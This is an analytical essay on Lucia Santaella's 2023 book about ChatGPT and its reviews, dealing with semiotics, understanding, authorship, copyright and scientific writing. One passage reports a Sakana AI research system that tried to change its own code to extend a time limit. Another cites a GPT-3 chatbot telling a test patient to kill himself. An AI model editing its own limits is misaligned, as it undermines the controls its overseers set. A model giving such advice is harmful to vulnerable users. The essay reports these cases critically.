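# Lucia Santaella's "Há como deter a invasão do ChatGPT?" (2023)

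## The book, its author and its first readers in Brazil

*Há como deter a invasão do ChatGPT?* ("Is there a way to stop the invasion of ChatGPT?") is a book by the Brazilian semiotician Lucia Santaella. The São Paulo publisher Estação das Letras e Cores published it in August 2023, about nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes texts in conversation with its users. The book has 124 pages and is part of the series "Interrogações" ("Questions"). Silva (2023), in a review with the same title, describes its six chapters as "semi-independent". They discuss how this technology affects art, science, education and the idea of intelligence.

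Santaella's field is semiotics, the study of signs. A sign is anything that stands for something to someone, such as a word, a photograph or a siren. She works in the tradition of the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), who distinguished the sign, the object it stands for, and the effect it has on the mind that receives it. For example, smoke is a sign of fire to a person who sees it and looks for the exit. Peirce's definition does not start from words, so it applies equally to pictures and sounds, and Santaella extends it to what machines produce.

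ChatGPT is an example of generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound from patterns learned in large collections of examples. It is built on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict words. A neural network is a program made of many simple linked units, whose links grow stronger or weaker in training. ChatGPT writes and answers questions by predicting words over and over.

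### The six chapters

Ferraro and Coelho (2024) give the fuller account of the contents in *Há como deter o ChatGPT?*. In chapter 1 Santaella explains how ChatGPT works and introduces the vocabulary of the field, including the Transformer, the network design ChatGPT is based on. Chapter 2 is about the dangers in its fluent language, which she calls "hidden demons": the system can write coherent sentences that are false, and it has no ethics of its own. In chapter 3 she discusses authorship, creativity and autonomy, including image generators such as DALL-E and Midjourney. In chapter 4 she asks how text from ChatGPT may enter academic work and what AI already does for researchers. Chapter 5, "Dilemas e desafios da educação" ("Dilemmas and challenges of education"), is about teaching and assessment.

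The last chapter is titled "Os dados estão lançados". In Portuguese, *dados* means both dice and data, so the title means both that the die is cast and that the data are out in the world. Santaella returns to whether such systems are intelligent and ends by warning about the companies that own them and the lack of settled regulation. Silva thinks the quick answer to the question in the book's title is yes, through regulation, but he stresses how many ambivalences she finds.

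### Santaella's earlier work

Santaella holds a full professorship at PUC-SP, the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo, where she teaches in two postgraduate programmes, one in communication and semiotics and the other in technologies of intelligence and digital design. A profile in *Revista do Livro*, the journal of Brazil's national library (Fundação Biblioteca Nacional, 2024), describes her as one of the main people who made Peirce's thought known in the country. She was president of the Charles S. Peirce Society in 2007. By the time Barcelos interviewed her for *Lucia Santaella* (2022), she had published more than 50 books and become the first holder of the Oscar Sala chair at the University of São Paulo. She had already written about falsehood in two of those books, one on post-truth (2018) and one on the power of lies (2021), before she raised her worry about machines that write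 falsehoods fluently in the ChatGPT book. The same publisher issued all three.

Santaella had set out her view of machines like ChatGPT in *Neo-humano* (2022), whose subtitle is "the seventh cognitive revolution of Sapiens". There she argues that humans have always used language to move memory and intelligence outside the body. She begins with two human weaknesses, that memory dies with the brain and that speech vanishes once spoken. People overcame both by making images on cave walls and later by writing, first with pictures and eventually with alphabets. Santaella sees these marks as records, but also as the point at which human cognition began to grow outside the body while remaining connected to it through signs. In her account, intelligence kept growing outside the body because the skull limited the growth of the brain.

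Printing sped the process up. Photography, the phonograph and cinema, followed by radio and television, amplified sight and hearing. In her account, computers go a step further, AI above all, because with it machines simulate the attributes that make up intelligence. She divides this history into seven cultures: speech, writing, the printed book, mass communication, "the media", the digital and data. She added the fifth, "the media", herself. As she explained to Ormaneze (2024), in *O que pode a inteligência artificial?*, it was a transitional period of remote controls, video recorders and cable television that prepared people for life with computers.

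Santaella's argument rests on two premises. The first is that intelligence has its source in spoken language, which has since branched into many other kinds of sign. The second is that every language needs social and technical means of producing and transmitting it. Here she also disagrees with the philosopher Andy Clark, whose theory of the extended mind holds that a person's thinking can include tools outside the head. She objects that Clark extends the mind from the body to its tools without anything to connect the two. For her, the connection is the sign, which can exist equally well in a mind and on an external device.

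The thesis is an attractive way to approach ChatGPT because a machine that writes is less shocking as a late episode in a very old story. Santaella was already writing in 2022 that AI "came to stay, grow and multiply", so a reader of *Neo-humano* could guess that she would not recommend trying to expel ChatGPT. But she does not mistake growth for improvement. She says that intelligence grows along with its own poisons, and she rejects the word "progress" as an invention that feeds capitalist ideals. The thesis is weak because its series is so long that it includes very different things. Unlike a cave painting, which keeps what somebody put there, ChatGPT composes sentences that nobody put there, so the older examples cannot settle whether it is still an extension of the person who uses it.

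Santaella published another book, *A inteligência artificial é inteligente?* ("Is artificial intelligence intelligent?"), between *Neo-humano* and the one on ChatGPT. It appeared in March 2023 from Almedina, under its Edições 70 imprint, and is easy to confuse with the ChatGPT book, also from 2023. Its title repeats a section heading from *Neo-humano*. Over eight chapters, Santaella discusses Peirce's ideas of consciousness and intelligence alongside theories of human learning and types of machine learning, then weighs the strengths and weaknesses of humans and machines as learners. She also explains why the action of signs counts as intelligent action and why such action comes in degrees. The book has no chapter or section on ChatGPT.

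### The texts around the book

The two reviews quote only a few lines of the ChatGPT book. Santaella's other writing from around the same time is the best guide to the reasoning behind those lines, since she often uses the same material in several texts.

Santaella told *Revista do Livro* that generative AI, and ChatGPT in particular, made its impact on her in January 2023. On 9 February she submitted an article, *Balanço crítico preliminar do ChatGPT* ("Preliminary critical assessment of ChatGPT"), to the journal *Famecos*, which accepted it on 26 April and published it on 31 October. She had submitted the article six months before the book came out, but it appeared more than two months after the book.

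One passage is nearly identical in the article and the book. In the article, Santaella writes that ChatGPT competes with the human ability to converse, read, write and answer, and so wounds the pride implicit in saying "I am the one who creates" or "I am the one who writes". Ferraro and Coelho quote almost the same sentence from the book. They discuss it under the last chapter, but it may come from an earlier one, since they place it at e-book location 1224 and the only other quotation they give a location for at 1870. There are also smaller similarities. The jobbing worker is "multi-talented" in the article and, according to Silva, "multiperformance" in the book. The phrase about dice and data, which became a chapter title, already appears in the article's pages on education.

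The article is most useful for chapters 4 and 5, because science and education are two of its three main subjects. The third, literary creation, is relevant to chapter 3, but Santaella deliberately left out image generators. Her interview with Ormaneze is more helpful on images and copyright. A later text, "A IA Generativa: dilemas e desafios da educação", is also useful on education. It opens the collective volume *Chatgpt Volume 2* (2024), and its title is nearly the same as that of the book's fifth chapter.

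Two other articles address themes similar to those of the final chapter. *A expansão artificial da inteligência humana* (Santaella, 2023) discusses the artificial expansion of human intelligence. Santaella and Kaufman (2024) develop the remark about pride into the hypothesis that generative AI is inflicting a fourth "narcissistic wound" on humanity, Freud's term for a discovery that removes humans from the central place they had given themselves.

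None of these texts can replace the book as a source for its details, because Santaella had half a year to revise what she wrote in February, and by 2024 she was responding to newer systems. In the conversation with Ormaneze, she discusses GPT-4o, a model that handles sound and images as well as text, and calls its imitation of humans astonishing.

### Two friendly reviews

Silva, of the University of Sorocaba, published his review in the journal *Tríade* in 2023. He most values the position from which Santaella writes, since her training in philosophical and cognitive semiotics brings her close to the cognitive sciences, where researchers have been thinking about AI for some seventy years. He reads the book as a set of provocations about something still "in full flight", and considers this a strength. He concludes that it is a document without equal in Portuguese, and offers no criticism.

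Silva quotes page 38, where Santaella writes that ChatGPT talks like people "with no idea of what it is saying". Yet in the *Famecos* article Santaella calls it mere prejudice in favour of human exclusivity to complain that the system does not understand what it reads and writes. Her belief in degrees of intelligence may reconcile these positions. On page 44, also quoted by Silva, Santaella calls ChatGPT an extension of our capacity to think and speak, stripped of self-understanding and ethics. A system might then act intelligently without grasping that it does so. But the reader has to work out this connection, and Silva does not mention the tension. Ferraro and Coelho do not mention it either, though they report that the program's answers only seem to show understanding and, a few pages later, that Santaella rebuts those who doubt what AI can do.

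Their review appeared in *Galáxia* in 2024. They praise the book for language that lay readers can follow and references recent enough to be useful to researchers, and they credit Santaella's long teaching experience for making it engaging. They recommend it very warmly to anyone interested in AI. Their one reservation is about what Brazilian schools would need before they could follow her advice. They list the terms covered in the technical chapter but don't assess its explanations.

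Their summary calls for some caution. They add material from UNESCO documents, a study for the European Parliament and journalism about a computer-generated portrait that sold for 433,000 dollars in 2018, and they do not always make clear which examples are Santaella's. They also say she urges readers to give up the notion of the "Anthropocene", the proposed geological age of human impact on the planet. She more probably meant anthropocentrism, the habit of putting humans at the centre, which fits the surrounding argument and which Silva says she criticises.

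Both reviewers had academic ties to Santaella. Ferraro was a doctoral student in communication and semiotics at PUC-SP, the programme in which Santaella teaches and which publishes *Galáxia*. Coelho coordinated a working group on responsible AI in education at the Oscar Sala chair, which Santaella was the first to hold. Their praise may be fair, but it carries a little less weight because it comes from colleagues. No press reviews or publisher's previews of the book have been found.

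### Citations and interviews

In academic work, "Santaella (2023)" can refer to either book or to one of the articles, so a citation count by author and year would credit some citations to the wrong work. *Reflexões sobre caminhos e possibilidades para integrar a inteligência artificial no processo* (Santana and Rezende, 2025), a conference paper on creative learning, cites "Santaella (2023)" for the warning that people fascinated by efficient AI may hand over thinking itself to the machine. Its reference list gives the Almedina book, although the subject suggests the ChatGPT book and its chapter on education.

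Santaella's standing as a commentator on AI is easier to establish. Carmen Lucia Souza da Silva interviewed her about AI in museums and heritage in *Inteligência Artificial, Museus e Patrimônio* (2023). Ormaneze asked her about research pauses, threatened professions, creativity and literary prizes, and about what semiotics has to do with AI. She replied that it has everything to do with AI, because Peirce's notions of intelligence and consciousness let us understand AI as an artificial extension of human intelligence and avoid much of the nonsense about how stupid it is.

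In *Revista do Livro*, the editor, Ana Maria Haddad Baptista, introduces Santaella as a great specialist in AI. In the interview that follows, Santaella more modestly says that she is not a specialist in computing and only likes to read and listen to those who are. She adds that she is not a jurist who could pronounce on the regulation of AI, or a political scientist. She claims competence on what AI does to people, to their social practices and to their idea of what a human being is. She does not always keep to those limits (she gave Ormaneze a firm opinion on copyright in an interview the same year), but they are a sensible guide to which parts of her book deserve most trust. Neither interview mentions the ChatGPT book. In both, when Santaella refers to her own account of how culture and technology reached this point, the recent book she names is *Neo-humano*.

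## ChatGPT as a technology of language

Santaella's main claim is that ChatGPT is a "technology of language", a system that is more than a tool because it works inside speech and writing. She argues this mostly in the article she submitted in February 2023, drawing more on linguistics than on computing.

### Two axes of a sentence

The linguists Ferdinand de Saussure, Louis Hjelmslev and Roman Jakobson treated a language as a system of differences rather than a stock of ready-made contents in the mind. In their view, a word gets its value from its relations with other words along two axes. The axis of combination relates it to the words before and after it in the sentence, and the axis of selection relates it to the absent words that could have taken its place. Santaella calls these axes contiguity and similarity, and stresses that they work at the same time.

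Santaella then argues that language has statistical regularities. Her first example is Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Gold-Bug", whose hero cracks a cipher by assuming that its most common symbol stands for *e*, the most common letter in English. Her second is the telegraph, whose code she says follows the frequency of sounds. Strictly, it follows the frequency of letters, so in Morse code *e* is a single dot, while the rare *q* takes four signals. She concludes that the statistics inside ChatGPT are not foreign to the way people automatically combine words when they speak.

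The sentence "The child drinks milk" shows what she means. Suppose "the child" appears 1,000 times in a collection of texts, and "drinks" comes next 200 times. The probability of "drinks" after "the child" is then 200/1,000, or 0.2. The table gives the words that follow "drinks", with "the calf" as a second subject for comparison. The counts are all invented.

| Last word | Count after "the child drinks" | Probability | Count after "the calf drinks" | Probability |
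|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 90 | 0.45 | 10 | 0.20 |
| milk | 70 | 0.35 | 40 | 0.80 |
| juice | 36 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.00 |
| ink | 4 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Total | 200 | 1.00 | 50 | 1.00 |

The column of last words is the axis of selection, and the row of words leading up to it is the axis of combination. Changing one word in that row, from "child" to "calf", raises the probability of "milk" from 0.35 to 0.80. The probability that "the child" continues with "drinks milk" is 0.2 × 0.35, or 0.07.

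Amaral and Xavier (2022) give a Portuguese example in *A inteligência artificial e o novo patamar da interação humano-máquina*. After "machado de" ("axe of"), a model is more likely to produce "mão" ("hand") in a text about tools and "Assis" in a text about literature, because Machado de Assis is Brazil's most famous novelist. A real model calculates these probabilities from its parameters, which are numbers adjusted in training. Because it doesn't rely on a table of counts, it can continue a sentence that nobody has written before. GPT-3, the predecessor of the first ChatGPT model, has 175 billion parameters.

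The analogy is good up to this point, but a difference in value is not a frequency. Saussure's own example was that English "sheep" has a different value from French *mouton* because English has a separate word, "mutton", for the meat. If people wrote about mutton half as often, the word counts would change, but the contrast between "sheep" and "mutton" would not. Saussure also compared language to chess, where a knight's value depends on the rules and the other pieces, not on how often players move it. Frequencies describe how people use a language, which he distinguished from the language system itself. Santaella's argument therefore needs more support than Poe's cipher and the telegraph provide, since they show only that language use is statistically regular.

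A trained network supports her argument better than either example. In training, words that occur in similar surroundings acquire similar internal numbers, so the network also learns something about which words can replace each other. But it learns this from use, and it may not arrive at the same system of contrasts as a speaker.

### Two technical slips

The February article contains two errors about how neural networks work. The reviews do not quote the book's technical explanations, so there is no reason to assume the book repeats the errors.

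First, Santaella swaps the functions of two kinds of neural network. She writes that convolutional networks process sequences, such as the words of a sentence, and that recurrent networks use filters and recognise images. In fact, a recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and retains some information from earlier steps, while a convolutional network passes small filters over an image to pick out features such as edges. In *Novos dilemas da IA*, Santaella (2024) later cites a textbook that correctly calls recurrent networks a natural way to model sequential data. The swap does little harm because ChatGPT uses the Transformer instead of either design. As she rightly says, the Transformer made it possible to spread training over many processors at once.

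The second slip is more important. The article describes training as removing words from texts at random and having the model fill the gaps from the words around them. Google's BERT, a 2018 language model that Santaella also mentions, was trained this way. GPT models learn to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. Given "The child ___ milk", a gap-filling model can use "milk" to guess "drinks", but a GPT model can use only "The child". The error makes her analogy seem closer than it is, because in structural linguistics a word gets its value from the neighbours on both sides.

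In *A inteligência artificial generativa como quarta ferida narcísica do humano*, Santaella and Kaufman (2024) correctly explain that ChatGPT strictly predicts a "token", which may be only part of a word, and that this is why it sometimes invents words. They also say that it picks the top-ranked candidate, which does not fit their remark that the same request produces different texts. ChatGPT usually picks a candidate at random, weighted by the probabilities, so in the invented example it would write "milk" about 35 times in 100.

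### Life outside the text

Santaella uses structural linguistics to explain why ChatGPT is fluent and Peirce to explain why it fails. She thinks its most serious weakness is its lack of common sense, which it shares with every other AI program. She writes that to lack common sense is to be imprisoned in a realm made strictly of language. She rejects the idea that there is nothing outside the text, which she attributes to structuralists and their successors. People interpret words partly from contexts they have lived through, while an algorithm can use only the contexts that exist in texts.

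Santaella and Kaufman report a test that illustrates the point. GPT-3 failed when asked how many feet fit in a shoe. People know the answer from wearing shoes and rarely have a reason to write it down.

Santaella also attributes bias to this confinement. Because ChatGPT lacks common sense and faithfully reflects the associations in its training data, it can repeat hate speech and racist or sexist stereotypes. She cites a test by the health company Nabla, in which a GPT-3 chatbot told a supposed patient that he should kill himself. Cleaning the data too thoroughly can also cause problems. If developers removed every passage about sex as dangerous, she notes, a model might answer that sexism doesn't exist. The examples are good, but they show the influence of the data more than the lack of a life outside it, since people with plenty of lived experience also repeat stereotypes.

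Santaella's account of hallucination, the production of false statements with no basis in fact, is less convincing. She says that the algorithms hallucinate when they cannot answer, which is what they were trained to do. But a model that hallucinates is still doing what it was trained to do. It continues the text with probable words, using the same procedure whether the result is true or false. She fears that researchers will trust invented answers because they sound human, and that the "varnish of objectivity" will make scientific rigour seem unnecessary. The shared procedure strengthens this practical warning, since invented answers read like correct ones.

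### Tool, machine or apparatus

Santaella asks educators to give up "without reservations" the idea that ChatGPT is a mere tool. It imitates and multiplies mental operations, and it wounds human pride because it has moved into speech and writing, the ability she believes makes us human. She argues more broadly that language has always depended on technology. In *Inteligência contínua* (2023), she identifies the body's own vocal apparatus as the first such technology. In her article on the artificial expansion of intelligence, she explains that speech and gesture feel natural only because they are still part of the body, and that people start to resist when a technique moves outside the body, as memory did with writing.

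She then says that even the word "machine" no longer fits, though she uses it in the preceding sentence. She finds it misleading because people picture a thing of separate parts that works within rigid limits. In 1997 she still counted computers as machines, in a classification described by Amaral and Xavier. In it, machines extend first the muscles, then the senses and finally, with computers, the brain. Muscular machines make objects, and sensory machines such as the camera, which she was already calling "apparatuses", make signs.

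Santaella prefers "apparatus", the Czech-Brazilian philosopher Vilém Flusser's term for the camera. She thinks it does justice to the ingenuity built into such devices, from the black box of photography to that of neural networks. Flusser's idea was more unsettling, because his photographer does not know what happens inside the camera and can take only the pictures its program allows. Applied to ChatGPT, this would mean that people who write with it are choosing among possibilities set by a company. Santaella worries about the secrecy of the model, its data and its code, so the term fits her argument better than her stated reason for using it suggests.

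### Does it understand?

Santaella considers it prejudice to complain that ChatGPT does not understand. This view still has to be reconciled with two passages Silva quotes from the book, in which she says that ChatGPT has no idea what it is saying (p. 38) and lacks self-understanding (p. 44). The first is her reason for wanting the ethics to come from users as well as developers.

Santaella's theory of intelligence removes part of the contradiction. In the article on artificial expansion, she distinguishes consciousness, which is inward and hard to share, from intelligence, which is both inward and outward and which people share through language. She argues that AI algorithms are intelligent mainly because they learn, organise themselves, correct their errors and reach their goals. In the book, she also judges them by their results. In a passage that Ferraro and Coelho quote, she writes that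 these other intelligences lead people to do things they would not do without them, from making a difficult diagnosis to flooding networks with fake news.

On this view a system can be intelligent without understanding itself, so page 44 is consistent with the article. Page 38 is harder to reconcile with it. Having an idea of what one is saying concerns the subject matter, and on a theory based on performance, a system that summarises a contract correctly should count as having some idea of what is in it. Santaella can avoid this problem by taking "idea" to mean conscious grasp. Her theory is then consistent, but she is unfair to the critics she accuses of prejudice, who may mean the same thing when they say that ChatGPT does not understand. She made that charge herself in 2024, when she and Kaufman wrote that GPT-3 had no comprehension at all, only a statistical capacity to associate words.

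Santaella's plain statement that the algorithms are intelligent also seems hard to reconcile with a description of her other 2023 book, *A inteligência artificial é inteligente?*, carried by the bookseller BookBeat. According to that description, intelligence is above all performative, a way of acting to reach goals, "provided it passes through the sieve of ethics". By this definition, a system without ethics could be intelligent only together with the people who supply the ethics, which would fit her description of ChatGPT as an extension of human abilities.

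Later in 2024, Santaella went further and argued that AI thinks and reasons. Following Peirce, she defined thinking as the flow of signs in action and reasoning as the same action under self-control. She set aside the feelings and desires that accompany human thought and considered only its logical structure. In her view, neural networks perform induction when they generalise from samples and deduction when they calculate. Only humans could still perform abduction, Peirce's name for the inspired guess that leads to a discovery.

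Santaella defines thinking clearly enough, but she does not show where the self-control comes from. She notes that a network adjusts the weights in its equations and asks what would count as reasoning if this does not. By that standard, any statistics package reasons. She also says that humans choose the designs, train the algorithms and set the targets, which places much of the control outside the system. Her better example is o1, the OpenAI model that prompted the essay, because its developers built it to spend longer on a problem before answering.

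In the same essay she discusses a research system from the company Sakana AI that tried to change its own code to extend a time limit. She compares this to living things' wish to survive and to the androids of *Blade Runner*. According to the company, the system gave its experiments more time instead of making them run faster, which can be explained without a wish to survive.

The best-known argument on the other side is older than ChatGPT. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system that learns only from linguistic form cannot learn meaning, no matter how much text it is given. Their argument depends largely on their definition of linguistic meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and a communicative intent, because a text contains the forms but not the intentions behind them.

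Santaella accepts much of Bender and Koller's premise, since she too thinks that ChatGPT is confined to language, but she resists their conclusion. Structuralism supports her here, because if a word's value comes from its relations with other words, a model can learn a good deal of that value from texts. Peirce helps her less than she suggests. For him, a sign has an object as well as an effect on a mind, and a model trained on text reaches those objects only through what people have written about them. Bender and Koller have the better case about systems that learn only from text, but their argument is less decisive for ChatGPT, which OpenAI also trained on people's ratings of its answers, and whose later models handle images and sound.

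Amaral and Xavier, writing in the PUC-SP journal *TECCOGS*, seem at first to go further than Santaella. In their abstract, they credit machines with the "semiotic competence" to produce and understand many kinds of sign. In the article itself, they say machines are only on the way to acquiring it, and ask what kind of competence it could be, given that living things process signs through a body situated in the world. They point out that nobody has an instrument for measuring comprehension. For them, knowing that a machine can fool us is enough, and disinformation is the more urgent problem. They make a good case that machines produce signs competently, but leave open whether machines understand them.

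Researchers were still debating this in 2026. Like Santaella, Barbosa (2026) starts from Peirce in *Hermenêutica dos signos e algoritmos*, but questions the habit of saying that machines can interpret language. In *Além do Fausto e do hype*, Gambetta (2026) describes large language models as fundamentally recombining language statistically. Santaella could agree with that description and still deny that it settles whether the models are intelligent.

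### The limits of 2023, three years later

Santaella's February article also lists more practical faults, mostly from press reports. ChatGPT did not search the web, had no information about events after 2021, gave no sources and made mistakes in simple arithmetic. Santaella gave these faults little weight, writing that they were for the developers to deal with and that the system would change because billions of dollars were being invested in it.

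She was right about that. By 2026 ChatGPT could search the web and link to the pages it used. A model's training data still ends at some date, but a search can find what has happened since. Links only partly solve the lack of sources, because the linked page may not support the sentence next to it. Her advice to check answers against authoritative texts is still good.

Arithmetic errors were once a standard objection to language models. Santaella and Kaufman describe a test in which GPT-3 did easy sums correctly but failed when the numbers had a few more zeros. Later in 2024, Santaella reported that o1 could solve harder mathematical problems than earlier models, and by 2026 language models were doing research-level mathematics. This also challenges her claim about abduction, which she had qualified with "for now". A new proof usually depends on a good guess about which path to follow, so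 she would need another reason to call such guesses exclusively human.

Other limits still hold. Models produce fluent falsehoods and reflect biases in their data, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data of the leading commercial systems. The common-sense limit has changed. Santaella told Ormaneze in 2024 that generative AI now deals with images and sounds as well as words, so "confined to language" is true only if language includes every kind of sign. In *Novos dilemas da IA*, Santaella instead locates the limit in the body, writing that AI remains outside the world we walk on.

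That version is harder to refute, but it may explain less. In the same essay, Santaella takes from Peirce the idea that reality is the first to say "no" to our mistakes. An AI agent gets this kind of "no" when it runs a program and receives an error message, even though it has no body and has not lived.

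## Authorship, art and scientific writing

In her February 2023 article, Santaella calls authorship the trunk from which all of ChatGPT's other consequences for people branch, because ChatGPT wounds the pride they take in writing and creating. She admits at once that this pride has a weak basis, since psychoanalysis has long exposed people's illusions about the "I", nobody speaks without obeying the rules of a language, and nobody creates from nothing. She also mentions Michel Foucault and Roland Barthes, the French theorists who questioned the idea of the author in the late 1960s, but doesn't discuss them because that would take several more articles.

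Barthes described every text as a fabric of quotations from countless sources, and a reader who accepts this can hardly object that ChatGPT only recombines what other people wrote. But authorship also means answering for a text, and Barthes's view doesn't excuse a newspaper that prints a libel. Santaella relies on pride in making a text when she discusses art and literature, and on the duty to answer for it when she discusses science. Her central idea needs both meanings to cover all the issues she derives from it. If ChatGPT gives a patient false medical advice, for example, nobody's pride is at stake, but nobody answers for the advice.

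### A fourth wound to human pride

Santaella and Kaufman develop the remark about pride into the hypothesis of a fourth narcissistic wound, starting from a short essay that Freud wrote after a Hungarian editor invited him in late 1916 to contribute to a journal. Freud wanted to explain to educated lay readers why people resisted psychoanalysis, and he thought the reason was emotional rather than intellectual. He argued that people always keep some of their love for themselves, which he called narcissism, and that science had wounded this self-love three times. Copernicus removed the Earth from the centre of the universe. Darwin showed that humans descend from other animals. Psychoanalysts then found that much of the mind works outside a person's knowledge and control.

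Santaella and Kaufman propose that ChatGPT is the fourth blow, because it has entered human language. They think this is also why it caused more uproar than the image generators released earlier in 2022, since those affected people who make pictures for a living, while ChatGPT affects everyone who speaks. They draw on the historian Bruce Mazlish, who argued in 1993 that people would have to give up the idea of a gap between themselves and machines, since the two had developed together.

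The hypothesis can explain why ChatGPT caused more fuss than predictive AI, which had been monitoring people and steering their choices for years. If people objected to AI in proportion to the harm it did, they would have protested earlier. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT was free, easy to use and reached 100 million users in two months, whereas most people never knowingly encounter the algorithm that scores their credit. To tell the explanations apart, one could compare people who have used ChatGPT equally often and see whether those who take the most pride in their writing object most. Santaella and Kaufman offer no evidence of this kind, so the fourth wound remains a plausible interpretation.

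It works less well as an answer to critics. Santaella and Kaufman write that wounded self-esteem is easy to detect behind the certainty that AI is not intelligent. They fairly complain that these critics rarely define intelligence. But a person with hurt pride can still have a good argument, and the strength of Bender and Koller's case about form and meaning doesn't depend on how they felt when they wrote it. The comparison with Copernicus also assumes what is in dispute, because we attribute the resistance he met to pride partly because we know he was right that the Earth moves.

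Santaella and Kaufman don't apply the diagnosis consistently. They criticise the historian Yuval Noah Harari and his co-authors for granting AI an autonomy it lacks, since ChatGPT needs a human user to start it. A few pages later, they treat a very similar remark, that the tool has no agency because humans make and program it, as a way of protecting human self-esteem.

Santaella was blunter when she spoke to Ormaneze. She said it was inevitable that people would raise problems about generative AI and natural that they would fear it, but she called aversion to it a form of "alienation". This does not account for people with a grievance, who can object without feeling wounded. Her article with Kaufman mentions artists and designers who protested because developers had used unauthorised copies of their work.

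### The artist as producer

Santaella sees artists and writers as producers rather than proud creators, who cannot create apart from the materials and technologies of their period. She takes this view from the German critic Walter Benjamin, who asked in "The Author as Producer" (1934) what place a work has in the production of its time, including the techniques its author uses and changes. She likes the approach because it avoids the tedious question "But is it art?"

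Santaella and Braga (2023), in *A Inteligência Artificial Generativa e os Desconcertos no Contexto Artístico*, illustrate the idea with paint. Renaissance painters depended on oil paint, and the Impressionists on the paint tube, which kept their colours from drying in the open air. Then came the camera, the computer and now image generators such as Midjourney. The American game designer Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which took him more than 80 hours and 900 versions, according to Santaella and Kaufman. Santaella and Braga spend little time on whether machines can create, because they think people who ask this imagine machines working alone, when machines always work with a person.

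The series shows well enough that artists can do serious work with new equipment. Allen chose among 900 versions, much as a photographer chooses among hundreds of shots. But unlike a tube of paint, an image generator depends on other painters' pictures.

Santaella also describes what these systems do in semiotic terms, as intersemiotic translation. The term comes from Jakobson and means carrying a meaning from one kind of sign into another. According to Silva, she writes in the book that generated images are closer to translations from words into pictures than to copies, and that they could lead to an unprecedented partnership between humans and AI.

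Santaella and Braga discuss an example of such a translation, a picture that Annika Nordenskiöld made with Midjourney. It looks like a black-and-white photograph of two women tenderly hugging an octopus. A prompt, the instruction a user types, can name the women, the octopus and the hug, but it will hardly specify every fold of their clothes or the way the light falls on their faces. An illustrator would supply these details from memory and imagination, while Midjourney supplies them from patterns it learned in other people's pictures. "Translation" is a good name for the step from the prompt to the image, but it doesn't explain where the other details come from.

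### Copies, resemblances and training

Some artists claim copyright when a generated image looks like their own work. In her conversation with Ormaneze, Santaella replied that the algorithms learn from millions of images and that copyright covers copies, not resemblances. She added that the problem is too complex for generalisations. She is largely right about style, since copyright protects particular works and anyone may paint in another painter's manner. But copyright also covers adaptations and partial copies, so a picture can infringe without being identical to the original.

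The artists can reply that the dispute starts before the system generates anything. Developers copied whole works to train it, usually without asking, whether or not any generated picture resembles an existing one. Santaella knows this argument, since she and Braga write that individual authors made every picture in the image bank. In *A criatividade nos prismas da Inteligência Artificial Generativa* (2024), she calls the use of training data without permission one of the sharpest issues in the debate on regulating AI. Her answer to Ormaneze therefore covers less of the dispute than her own articles do.

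By the start of 2026, courts had not agreed on whether companies could train AI models on copyrighted works without permission. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled on language models trained on books. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training was fair use, an exception in American copyright law, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. The company later agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the writers who sued had not shown enough harm to their market, though he wrote that training without permission would often be unlawful. In November the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy, because the model did not store the pictures. A week later a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorised. Santaella's distinction between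 copies and resemblances settles only part of such cases, since the judges also had to consider how the companies got the works, what the models retained and what happened to the market.

American law is closer to Santaella's view on whether a machine can be an author. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal of Stephen Thaler, who had named his AI system as the sole author of a picture. But people who create with such systems get less credit under American law than Santaella gives them. Allen said he had entered at least 624 prompts to make his picture, but in 2023 the US Copyright Office refused to register it because he would not exclude the parts Midjourney had generated.

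### Working at risk and working to order

Santaella separates artists from professionals in the creative industries. She told Ormaneze that artists work at risk, without knowing where the work will lead, while the professionals work to order. She expects job losses to be worst among the professionals. She and Braga say that artists fear imitation will wear away the originality of their work, while professionals fear for their jobs. Their main example is the strike that American screenwriters began in May 2023 over low pay from streaming and the use of AI material.

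The distinction is useful, although many people fall on both sides of it. An illustrator may pay for her own art with commissions and be unable to continue it if they stop.

In her 2024 article on creativity, Santaella finds near-unanimous agreement in the literature that AI enhances human creativity and does not compete with it. One study she summarises, by Zhou and Lee, covered more than 4 million artworks by over 50,000 users and found that text-to-image AI raised creative productivity by 25%. This helps artists who want to make more pictures. But if clients order the same number as before, 80 illustrators can do the work of 100, so AI can enhance every creator who uses it and still leave some of them without work.

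### An ally but not an author

In December 2022 a preprint on the use of ChatGPT in medical education appeared on medRxiv, a website where researchers post medical papers before peer review. It listed ChatGPT among its 12 authors. Santaella asks whether a chatbot can be a co-author and agrees with the journal editors who said it cannot.

Santaella reports the argument that an author must make a significant scholarly contribution, agree to be an author and take responsibility for at least part of the study. ChatGPT might meet the first condition, since it can draft a passage that a paper needs. It cannot meet the others. It will write "I agree" if asked, but it will write the opposite just as readily, and nobody can hold it to either statement. If the paper turns out to be false, ChatGPT has no reputation or job to lose. Santaella also quotes Richard Sever, a co-founder of medRxiv, who distinguishes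 the formal author of a paper from the writer of a document. He says that only people should be listed as authors, because authors take on legal responsibility.

In the book, Santaella seems to give a different reason why ChatGPT does not qualify as an author. According to Silva, she finds its answers fluent and objective but superficial, without sources or a human critical touch, though she thinks it can still be an ally to some degree. Ferraro and Coelho report that she wants AI systems to be allies in research, under proper regulation, and that she notes they already help to digitise article databases and correct prose.

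The argument from responsibility is the better one, because developers can make a model more critical and teach it to cite sources, but it would still have nothing to lose. The argument also fits Santaella's belief that AI is intelligent, since she can accept that ChatGPT does some of an author's work without accepting that it can be held responsible for that work.

By 2026 some conferences had a problem that this rule does not solve. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers of the 2027 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, write that AI has made it much easier to generate papers that solve important open problems, even for authors who do not understand the problem. They expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years.

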